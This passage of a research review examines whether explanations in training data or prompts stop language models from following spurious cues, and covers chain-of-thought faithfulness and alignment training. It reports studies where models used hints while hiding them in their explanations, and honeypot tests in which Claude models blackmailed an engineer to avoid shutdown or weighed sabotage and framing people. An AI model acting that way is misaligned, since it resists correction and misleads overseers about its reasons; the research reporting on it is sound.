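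For prompts, a smaller change to an existing experiment would be enough. Si and colleagues put their explanations between the review and the answer. Putting the same explanation after the answer ("1, because the review ends with an exclamation mark") would keep the evidence in the prompt but stop the model from restating the rule before it answers. Any remaining shift towards the punctuation rule would have to come from what the model had read.

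## How the effect depends on model size

Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from fine-tuning on explanations. Benefiting more could mean that their accuracy rises more when the training data contain a spurious cue, that they come to rely less on the cue, or that they lose less accuracy when there is no cue. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

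### GPT-3 in four sizes, and three smaller models

Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 and three smaller models from other families (BART, T5 and OPT), always placing the explanation before the answer. The table shows how adding explanations changed the results. The figures are averages of the paper's individual results over four datasets and, for skewed data, four cues.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, skewed data | Correlation with the cue | Accuracy, ordinary data |
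|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | −6.2 | 0.66 → 0.50 | −20.9 |
| T5-base | 220 million | −12.3 | 0.49 → 0.31 | −19.0 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | +0.5 | 0.49 → 0.30 | −5.4 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | +1.8 | 0.73 → 0.61 | −13.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | +5.1 | 0.68 → 0.51 | −6.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | +8.4 | 0.56 → 0.33 | −5.1 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | +6.3 | 0.39 → 0.20 | −1.8 |

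The clearest trend is in the last column, where the accuracy lost on ordinary data shrinks at every step within the GPT-3 series, from 13.2 points to 1.75.

The accuracy gains on skewed data follow model size less closely. The paper's text reports an average gain of 6.85 points for davinci and 95% of that for Curie, but neither figure matches the paper's tables. The 6.85 depends on a gain of 12.1 points on CREAK, where the table shows 10.0. Calculated from the tables, the average gain is 6.3 points for davinci and 8.4 for Curie.

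Curie's two-point lead in average gain is weak evidence that it learns better than davinci. The lead may be chance, because what appear to be two runs of davinci with the same e-SNLI cue differed by nine points. It also comes entirely from ComVE, the task of picking the more sensible sentence. Davinci scored 92% there without explanations, even after skewed training, so it had little room to improve. On the other three datasets, davinci gained about 8.5 points and Curie 6.7.

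A fairer comparison asks how much of the damage from the cue the explanations repair:

share repaired = accuracy gained on skewed data / accuracy lost to the cue without explanations

Without explanations, the cue lowered Davinci's score by 12.8 points. Adding explanations recovered 6.3 of those points, or 49%. The share recovered was 39% for Curie, 21% for Babbage and 8% for Ada. By this measure, explanations helped more with each increase in model size.

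As with T5-base, the accuracy drop between ordinary and skewed training is a misleading measure of how much explanations helped. Explanations reduced the drop by 15 points for Ada and only 8 for davinci, but 13.2 of Ada's 15 points came from lower accuracy after ordinary training.

Larger GPT-3 models relied less on the cues even without explanations. Adding explanations reduced the correlation by about a sixth for Ada, a quarter for Babbage, two-fifths for Curie and half for davinci. But size didn't help with every cue. When the length of a post predicted whether it was offensive, explanations changed the correlation from 0.68 to 0.71 for Ada, from 0.68 to 0.70 for Curie and from 0.77 to 0.67 for davinci.

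With explanations, the answers of T5 and BART correlated less with the cue but were also less accurate. Both models averaged just under 50% accuracy after skewed training with explanations, about what guessing would give. Random guesses don't correlate with any cue, so the lower correlation is poor evidence that these models had switched to the intended rule. On the offensive posts, their reliance on the cues even rose.

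OPT doesn't fit a simple size trend. It has half as many parameters as Ada, yet it lost less than half as much accuracy on ordinary data, and its correlation with the cue fell further. The researchers adjusted OPT's learning rate and training length for some tasks but mostly kept the default settings for GPT-3, which may explain part of the difference.

### Size when the answer comes first

Ross and colleagues compared two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, with every model answering before explaining. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more robustness from explanations or lost less. With 1,000 SNLI examples, BART-large gained more than BART-base on four of the five tests and less on HANS. With more data, explanations reduced the robustness of BART-base but not of BART-large. GPT-2 with 2,500 examples was one exception to the overall pattern, and many of the differences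 are small.

Ross and colleagues saw no effect of size when they compared models from different families. On HANS, for example, explanations lowered T5-large's accuracy by 1.1 points but raised the accuracy of BART-base, a much smaller model, by 1.0.

Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, using Qwen1.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much each way of training on explanations changed average accuracy, compared with training on answers alone.

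| What the model learns to write | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation, then the answer | −12.1 | −8.5 | −4.4 |
| The answer, then the explanation | −5.3 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Answer and explanation as separate examples (Mix) | −2.9 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| The same, with a separate loss for each (Align) | +3.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

In the first three rows, the loss in accuracy shrinks as the model grows, as it did for GPT-3. Align, the only method that raised accuracy, helped the smallest model most. It also helped smaller models more on types of task that the models had not trained on, where its average lead over training on answers alone was 8.1 points for the 0.5-billion model, 4.2 for a 1.8-billion model and 1.1 for the 7-billion model.

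So larger models don't always gain more from explanations. Small models can gain more when long explanations don't crowd out the answer in training, partly because they have more to learn. The 32-billion-parameter model already scored 91.4% after training on answers alone. In Wadhwa and colleagues' distillation experiments, explanations placed after the answer also helped a smaller model more, raising accuracy by 9.9 points for GPT-2 and 6.5 for Gemma 2B, the largest of their three student models. However, their training settings may have been poorly suited to Gemma.

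These Qwen and distillation experiments measure how explanations affect ordinary accuracy. None of them planted a cue, so the trend with model size could be different for resisting one.

### Whether small models are misled by their own explanations

Ludan and colleagues suspect that small models lose accuracy because they write poor explanations and then base their answers on them. This is a guess, since they did not rate the smaller models' explanations, but it can be tested by having the model answer first. The explanation it writes then can't affect its answer, so if the guess is right, the loss on ordinary data should disappear and small models should no longer be at a special disadvantage.

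Results for BART-base seem to support this. When Ludan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 ordinary e-SNLI examples with the explanation before the answer, its accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 85.6% without explanations. Ross and colleagues used the same number of examples but put the answer first, and found that explanations gave a gain of 0.2 points. But they also trained for up to 50 passes through the data, where Ludan and colleagues used four, and mixed in copies of the examples without explanations. BART-base may simply have needed more training to learn to write an explanation and an answer in the same output.

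Shi and colleagues' Align models allow a cleaner test because the same weights can answer directly or explain first. Explaining first lowered average accuracy by 11.5 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 7.0 for the 7-billion and 3.7 for the 32-billion. This pattern is consistent with smaller models writing worse explanations and following them.

Misleading explanations can't account for the second row of the table above. Models trained to answer and then explain also lost accuracy, and the smallest lost the most, even though they answer before any explanation could mislead them. That loss must come from training, where learning to write explanations may take up capacity that a small network needs for answering. Align removed the loss by giving the answer its own share of the training signal, so part of the small models' disadvantage seems to come from how developers train them rather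 than from their size.

The results for individual datasets are consistent with both causes, because a fact that is hard to write correctly is also hard to learn to write. On ComVE, where an explanation needs a fact about the world (such as that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather), Ada lost 26.8 points on ordinary data and davinci lost 1.4. On the offensive posts, where explanations tend to follow a few set phrases, Ada lost 5.4 and davinci lost 4.0.

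Poor explanations alone can't account for the small models' continued reliance on the cue. After ordinary training with explanations, Ada got 52.4% of the ComVE questions right, hardly better than guessing. After skewed training with explanations, its answers had an average correlation of 0.83 with the cues. Explanations that were merely bad should have led to errors unrelated to the cue. Either the cue influenced Ada's explanations, or Ada answered by the cue regardless of what it had written.

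An experimenter could test whether Ada's weakness is in writing explanations or in using them by giving it davinci's explanations of the test inputs and asking only for the answers. If Ada's accuracy rose to near davinci's, the problem would be writing explanations, but if its answers still followed the cue, the problem would be using them. Camburu and colleagues' label network did very well in a similar test with human explanations.

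### Size in few-shot prompts

He and colleagues did not find that larger models gain more from explanations in a prompt. Human explanations raised average accuracy by 3.2 points for Mistral 7B and 3.8 for GPT-3.5, but lowered it by 2.6 for Llama 2 70B, which is ten times the size of Mistral. One would expect larger models to gain more because a small model may write poor explanations, even though explanations in a prompt can't take up any of its training.

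Every model improved when the prompt included GPT-3.5's explanations, but among the four open models, the larger ones gained less. Mistral 7B gained 6.8 points, Zephyr 7B 5.7, Vicuna 30B 4.0 and Llama 2 70B 3.3. The overlong explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples also hurt Llama 2 the most.

Honda and Oka report a larger improvement for stronger models, but the pattern is less consistent when their results are averaged over the eight adversarial test sets. The last two columns show the change relative to demonstrations without explanations.

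| Model | No explanations | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 70.3 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | +2.7 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8 billion) | 58.9 | +2.4 | +3.1 |

One result for the weakest model, the DeepSeek model, supports their claim. Explaining the wrong labels as well as the right one added only 0.6 points for it, compared with 1.9 to 3.9 for the others. Weighing several arguments against each other may need a stronger model. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate without explanations, gained the least overall, and Phi-4 gained almost as much as GPT-4o.

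The losses on ordinary test sets don't follow model size either. Explaining every label lowered Phi-4's average score on SNLI and QQP by 7.7 points but raised the smaller DeepSeek model's by 3.2.

### Differences in training

Models from different families also differ in their training data and in how much instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests) they received, and these differences can matter as much as size. For instance, Zephyr 7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B with the same number of parameters, but human explanations raised Mistral's accuracy on HANS by 2.0 points and lowered Zephyr's by 6.7.

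Ye and Durrett found the same thing in much larger models. On their artificial two-fact questions, putting an explanation before the answer lowered OPT's score by 10.9 points and GPT-3 davinci's by 2.4, though both models have 175 billion parameters. It raised the score of the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 by 14.9 points. Model size is therefore not the main reason for the difference.

Comparisons within one series are therefore the most informative. The four GPT-3 models all lacked instruction tuning, and the Qwen1.5 models were all chat versions. In both series, the loss on ordinary data shrank with size. Only the GPT-3 series also shows that explanations repair more of the damage from a planted cue in larger models. That finding is based on four models, most of them apparently trained once for each dataset and cue.

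### Strong models that already reason

Larger models also gain more from reasoning when they haven't been shown explained examples. Shi and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, writing an explanation before the answer made no difference to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised average accuracy by 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 at 32 billion. If a strong model already gains from reasoning on its own, explained examples will help it less.

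Honda and Oka's test of GPT-4o on ANLI is consistent with this. Reasoning alone helped as much as ordinary explanations, though explaining every label helped more. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons even without explanations, still gained 2.4 points from ordinary explanations, but perhaps only because plain demonstrations made it reason less.

Ordinary explanations probably add little on a familiar task for a strong model that reasons before answering, but explanations that demonstrate an unfamiliar procedure can still help it. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may gain less from either kind of explanation.

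These tests also leave out the case where explanations should matter most, when two different rules fit every demonstration. GPT-4o had already learned what entailment means, and more reasoning helped it apply that rule. But no model, however strong, can determine by reasoning alone which of two such rules the author had in mind. An explanation supplies that information, so its value in such cases needn't shrink as models improve.

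## Plausible explanations from models that still follow the shortcut

A *faithful explanation* states what determined the model's answer, while a plausible one only has to look like a good reason for it. Examples with explanations teach a model to write plausible explanations, and it can learn to do this well while still basing its answers on a spurious cue.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the explained username data gets the post about women as sports announcers, which opens with "@TheHout". It writes "This post implies that women are not competent" and answers "offensive". Both the explanation and the answer are right. If the model switches to "not offensive" when "@TheHout" is deleted, then the @ had determined its first answer and the explanation was unfaithful, though nobody could have noticed this from the explanation alone.

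Davinci seems to have behaved much like this. After training with explanations, its answers had a correlation of 0.915 with the presence of an @. If half the test posts had an @ and the exceptions were evenly spread, its answers matched the cue on about 96% of posts. The explanations it was trained on described what posts imply, so its own explanations probably seldom mentioned the @.

Fine-tuning on human explanations discourages a model that follows a shortcut from writing faithful explanations. If the model relies on usernames to classify posts, a faithful explanation would be "This post contains a username". The people who wrote the training explanations judged posts by their content, so that sentence is unlike anything in the training data and would raise the loss.

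### Explained demonstrations whose answer is always A

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of this problem. It tested GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that earlier models had done poorly on. The few-shot prompts contained multiple-choice questions with worked explanations and correct answers. In one version, the researchers reordered the options so that the right answer in every demonstration was (A). The position is a spurious cue, and the worked explanations give no reason to follow it.

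The researchers also tried other cues, such as a suggested answer in the question. When a cue pointed to a wrong option, the models often chose that option and wrote an explanation supporting it. The largest fall in accuracy for any cue was 36%, so the always-A pattern by itself may have lowered accuracy less. The explanations systematically failed to mention the cues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the result as evidence of a structural gap between the reasoning a model reports and the factors that drive its answers, not just of occasional lapses.

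The always-A experiment is directly relevant to the method because the demonstrations included explanations and the models still picked up the cue. The models also explained before they answered, the order that should give an explanation the most influence. On the simple Bayesian account, eight or so careful solutions should make "work out the answer" far more probable than "choose A". But a model doesn't have to settle on one rule. The pattern can make (A) more likely while the model otherwise works on the question, and its explanation can drift towards justifying (A).

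The experiment shows that a model can still follow a shortcut after seeing explained demonstrations, but the explanations may still have had some effect. In fine-tuning experiments by Ludan and colleagues, explanations roughly halved davinci's reliance on planted cues.

### Whether reasoning models mention the hints they use

Newer models write much longer chains of thought, but these do not reliably reveal what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by inserting a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and checking whether a model that changes its answer to B acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were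 longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions (300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond). The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

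Some newer models therefore do much better than 25%, but these rates are uncertain. When Young applied three methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their final answers. Suppression may not be the reason, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, and a model can mention a hint without having relied on it. Still, someone who reads only the short explanation beside an answer would miss most of these mentions.

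A hint is also easier to report than a cue learned from demonstrations, because it is a sentence in the question that the model can quote. The always-A pattern appears only when one compares several demonstrations, and after fine-tuning, the examples that taught the cue are no longer in the model's context. In another experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues, which is closer to the username case, reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often. Young reports that the models mentioned using them in less than 2% of cases.

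Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. The spurious cue in a skewed training set is always helpful, so models may rarely mention it either.

### Training models to explain what drove their answers

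Developers can train for faithfulness directly, but they need different explanations for it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built theirs from the model's behaviour instead of from human reasons. For each input x with predicted answer ŷ, they blanked out one word w at a time and measured its influence:

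influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The researchers based each training explanation on the word with the largest influence. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, this might be "hate". They then trained Tulu-2 models, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to give such explanations in one of three styles. To score the explanations, they edited the input as each one implied and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's results for the sentiment of short posts.

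| Style | Explanation for "I hate waking up early" | Score before training | Score after training | Gains on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The word "hate" | 0.140 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Redaction | The sentence with "hate" blanked out | 0.110 | 0.204 | Not reliably |
| Counterfactual | "I love waking up early" | 0.303 | 0.595 | Not reliably |

Training raised the score in 15 of 18 cases, which covered both model sizes, all three styles and three tasks (sentiment, natural language inference and news topics). Training on correct answers alone had little effect or lowered the scores. Only attribution carried over reliably to tasks outside the training data. Training on sentiment raised its score by 0.072 on natural language inference and 0.044 on news topics. Learning one style also tended to improve the others on the same task, so the models seem to have learned more than a fixed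 format.

The test is strict, so a score of 0.255 is better than it looks. If a post contains both "hate" and "awful", blanking out "hate" may not change the answer even if that word mattered most. The explanations that the researchers constructed for the 13-billion-parameter model name the most influential word by design, yet they scored only 0.304. The trained model's score was therefore fairly close to that of the explanations it learned from.

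For someone trying to convey an intended rule, the more serious limitation is that this training teaches a model to describe its shortcut more accurately without teaching it to give the shortcut up. If a model labels posts by the @, the procedure would find that the username has the most influence and train the model to give the username as its explanation. Doi and colleagues computed the loss only on the explanations, and the models' performance on the tasks did not change significantly. When a model follows a shortcut, training for faithfulness and training on the author's reasons therefore call for conflicting explanations.

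### Checking an explanation by editing the prompt

The edits that Doi and colleagues used involve single words in short texts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, extended the idea to free-text explanations of behaviour in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, came out of a research programme at Anthropic in August 2026 and works in four steps:

1. The system gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
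2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. This investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, about a program that picks a random number. The program multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 11. The parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min", and Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses. The investigator could therefore tell that the names were a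 spurious cue without relying on what Gemma wrote about its reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues score models using only the measured results of the edits, because many of the investigator's own explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points in either direction, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

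They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on data from such experiments. Training the models to predict with "yes" or "no" whether an edit would change their behaviour improved their performance on new investigations and on hint tests, which were not part of the training. Free-text explanations, which are closer to those discussed here, gave mixed results. On the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On the wider range of behaviours, the explanations produced after training helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

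Success with planted hints may therefore be weak evidence of success with other cues. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method in Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 in a more general setting.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about its own behaviour than an outsider does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each model's behaviour was predicted equally well by either model. At least for these small models, a self-explanation deserves no more trust than an explanation from a different model with the same evidence.

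The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that interpret a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Claude predicted the effects of edits no better with these tools than from the conversation alone. One of the tools described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour in most cases, but almost never described one as causing the other. The researchers note that such tools may be more useful where nobody can run a clean experiment.

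An investigation costs about $1–2, and other researchers have begun to reuse the system. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies it to Qwen3.6-27B and obtains 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler check, in which the model makes the edit itself. The model labels a text, changes it as little as possible to reverse the label, and then labels the new version. In one variant, it first names the main reason for its label and edits that part. If a model removed the insult from a post but left the @, and still answered "offensive", the reason it had named would not be enough to explain its answer.

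### Better answers without faithful explanations

A defender of the method can reply that the explanations are meant to improve the model's answers, and that they can do so even if the explanations the model writes are unfaithful. Both main groups of researchers take this position. Ludan et al. state that they do not claim their explanations make the model faithfully interpretable. He et al. warn that a model can give an accurate answer with an unfaithful or invented explanation, and they advise against relying on such explanations without further tests.

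The reply is sound but limited. Adding explanations to the examples nearly removed davinci's reliance on the cue about women and girls in e-SNLI, and that result holds whether or not the explanations davinci wrote were faithful.

But if the explanations needn't be faithful, we can't check whether the method has worked just by reading them. Even a thousand sensible explanations from the trained model are no evidence that it has dropped the shortcut, because the training data taught it to write explanations whether or not it still uses the shortcut. An explanation that mentions the cue is a useful warning, but a model can also rely on the cue without mentioning it.

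The test has to use inputs on which the cue and the intended rule give different answers. For the username data, there are four kinds of post:

| Post | Answer by the intended rule | Answer by the @ |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, with an @ | Offensive | Offensive |
| Harmless, with an @ | Not offensive | Offensive |
| Offensive, without an @ | Offensive | Not offensive |
| Harmless, without an @ | Not offensive | Not offensive |

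The skewed training set contains only posts from the first and last rows, and the two rules give different labels only in the middle rows. A test needs posts from both middle rows, because a model that calls every post harmless would get the second row right, and one that calls every post offensive would get the third right. An ordinary test set mixes all four rows, so its accuracy should be reported with a measure of how much the model relies on the cue, such as the prediction-feature correlation.

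When the cue is easy to edit, comparing the model's answers with and without it gives a more direct measure. An experimenter can add an @ to each test post that lacks one, remove it from each post that has one, and count how often the answer changes. This doesn't require correct labels, since a username shouldn't affect the answer. The same method can test a prompt, where reordering the options would reveal a preference for (A).

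Explanations could help most with unknown cues, but these are harder to test for. An investigator like the one in CHIVE can suggest edits that nobody had planned, but it finds only the causes it tests. It might never test whether a model relies on a cluster of sentence embeddings, and there may be no small edit that moves a post from one cluster to the other. Test data from a different source, where accidental cues are less likely to match the label in the same way, can show that something is wrong, but not which cue is responsible.

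## Reasons in alignment training data

Developers face the username problem on a larger scale when they train a model to behave well. This alignment training consists mostly of demonstrations of good conduct. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations of refusing to deceive people may have learned a norm against deception, or it may have learned to behave well only in similar situations. The intended rule is the norm, and the spurious cue is whatever the training situations have in common.

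Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Nearly all of the models' training in good conduct came from chats without tools. In tests where they acted on their own, reading and sending a company's emails, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced such behaviour. It concludes that teaching a model the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

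### Good conduct with more ethical reasoning

The tests were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The researchers used three of them for most comparisons, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 made the misaligned choice 22% of the time on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data can't have included descriptions of that test.

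As an obvious first remedy, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with an assistant that has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which a second model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right decision in a situation much like the test.

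The researchers then added a paragraph to the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) while it generated the responses. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted the paragraph before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only the scenario and the response. They again kept only transcripts with good conduct. In the new responses, the assistant more often reasoned about the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

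### Advice to people with dilemmas

A model trained on honeypots may do well in the test because it recognises a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that didn't resemble the test. In their "difficult advice" data, the user has the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant only gives advice, and nothing happens to it either way.

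In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The current limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a new limit and explains that the decision should also involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automatic system more authority.

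The researchers made the data in six steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave, into small sections.
2. Claude generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Claude wrote a first draft of the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for instance by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
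5. Claude answered the prompt, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole transcript next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots with ethical reasoning.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned choices |
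|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, good conduct with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without step 4 (better prompts) | 2% |
| Advice without step 6 (rewritten answers) | 19% |

(The post's introduction puts the rate after advice training at zero. The figure of 1% follows from its statement that step 6 made a 19-fold difference.)

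Of the models compared, the one trained on the advice data also had the best overall score on an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misconduct. It scored better than both models trained on honeypots with ethical reasoning.

Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that act on their own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may still have behaved well in some of the other 14.6% but reasoned incompletely, and the two models differ in far more than this part of their training.

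### Whether the reasons made the difference

The fall from 15% to 3% is the main evidence that reasons matter, but the two sets of transcripts also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample from each. In the sample produced without extra instructions, staff emails suggest that a ship-repair assistant should sabotage a rival system. The assistant refuses because sabotage "would compromise my integrity". So at least some of the transcripts behind the 15% result also contained reasons.

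In the other sample, an assistant faces an unfair comparison with another system and could falsify performance data. It goes through its obligations, then plans to finish its urgent work, record the problem openly, object to the flawed criteria and look for proper channels. This response contains more ethical reasoning, but it also better demonstrates what to do, so a model could have learned mostly from the plan and little from the reasons. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference, but their length or quality might.

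The result for step 6 is even harder to explain by the mere presence of reasons. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Yet the unrewritten answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and advice to somebody with a dilemma nearly always includes reasons. If any sensible reasons were enough, training on these answers should have lowered the rate much more. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or its agreement with the constitution, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

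The published comparisons lack two datasets that would make the cause clearer. One would keep the rewritten answers but delete the sentences that give reasons. The other would swap the reasons between answers that recommend the same action, since mismatched explanations produced part of the benefit in some earlier fine-tuning experiments.

"Reasons" here means text that the user sees. The researchers turned extended thinking off, so the data contained no private chain of thought. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a related method on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and checks both the model's reasoning and its answers against a constitution before training on them.

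Visible reasons can still affect what a model does if it writes them before acting. After advice training, a model that was about to be wiped listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and chose to comply. But models without this training also wrote about ethics first. One noted that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then went ahead because its main goal mattered more. Training changed which consideration the model's choice followed. It is uncertain whether the written reasoning led to the decision or only justified it, as with other explanations that models write. Researchers could learn more by having the trained model act without writing anything first.

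Good conduct can also carry over to new situations without added reasons. In another experiment, Anthropic left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added definitions of tools that the model didn't need and more varied system prompts. Reinforcement learning on this mixture improved the honeypot results faster than training on the plain chats alone, presumably because the model could no longer treat a bare chat as a sign that it should behave well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that OpenAI's training on realistic scenarios also brought improvements outside the domains it covered. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own responses instead of showing it explained answers, although the reward can favour well-explained responses.

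Anthropic made the models, the training data and the tests, so nobody outside the company can repeat these experiments exactly. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that the methods may depend on Anthropic's infrastructure and constitution.

### Different reasons for the same demonstrations

A cleaner way to test the effect of reasons is to keep the demonstrations identical and teach different reasons for them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a developer's description of how the model should behave. These documents include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first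 learn why*. The reasons therefore come in a large body of text before the demonstrations, rather than in a sentence attached to each one.

In a simple test, the demonstrations were chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Somebody might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same chats.

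The first model generalised to preferring cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The chats were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference. The documents had some effect without the cheese chats and a stronger one with them, so the models seem to have connected the cheese preferences with the value that explained them. In Bayesian terms, the documents raised the prior probability of one of the rules that fit the demonstrations.

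Li and colleagues then tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's honeypots, in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Their spec gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. Each demonstration was a conversation with one question and one answer.

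| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

(The figures are average rates of misaligned choices.)

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for the same result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of demonstration. But when Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000 demonstrations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misaligned choices with or without the documents, provided the demonstrations included a chain of thought.

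In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued for teaching the spec before a model has any concept of itself, because otherwise the model might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits and simply play along. One of the researchers noted that the agentic tests used models that had already been instruction-tuned.

### Explained rules and more detailed rules

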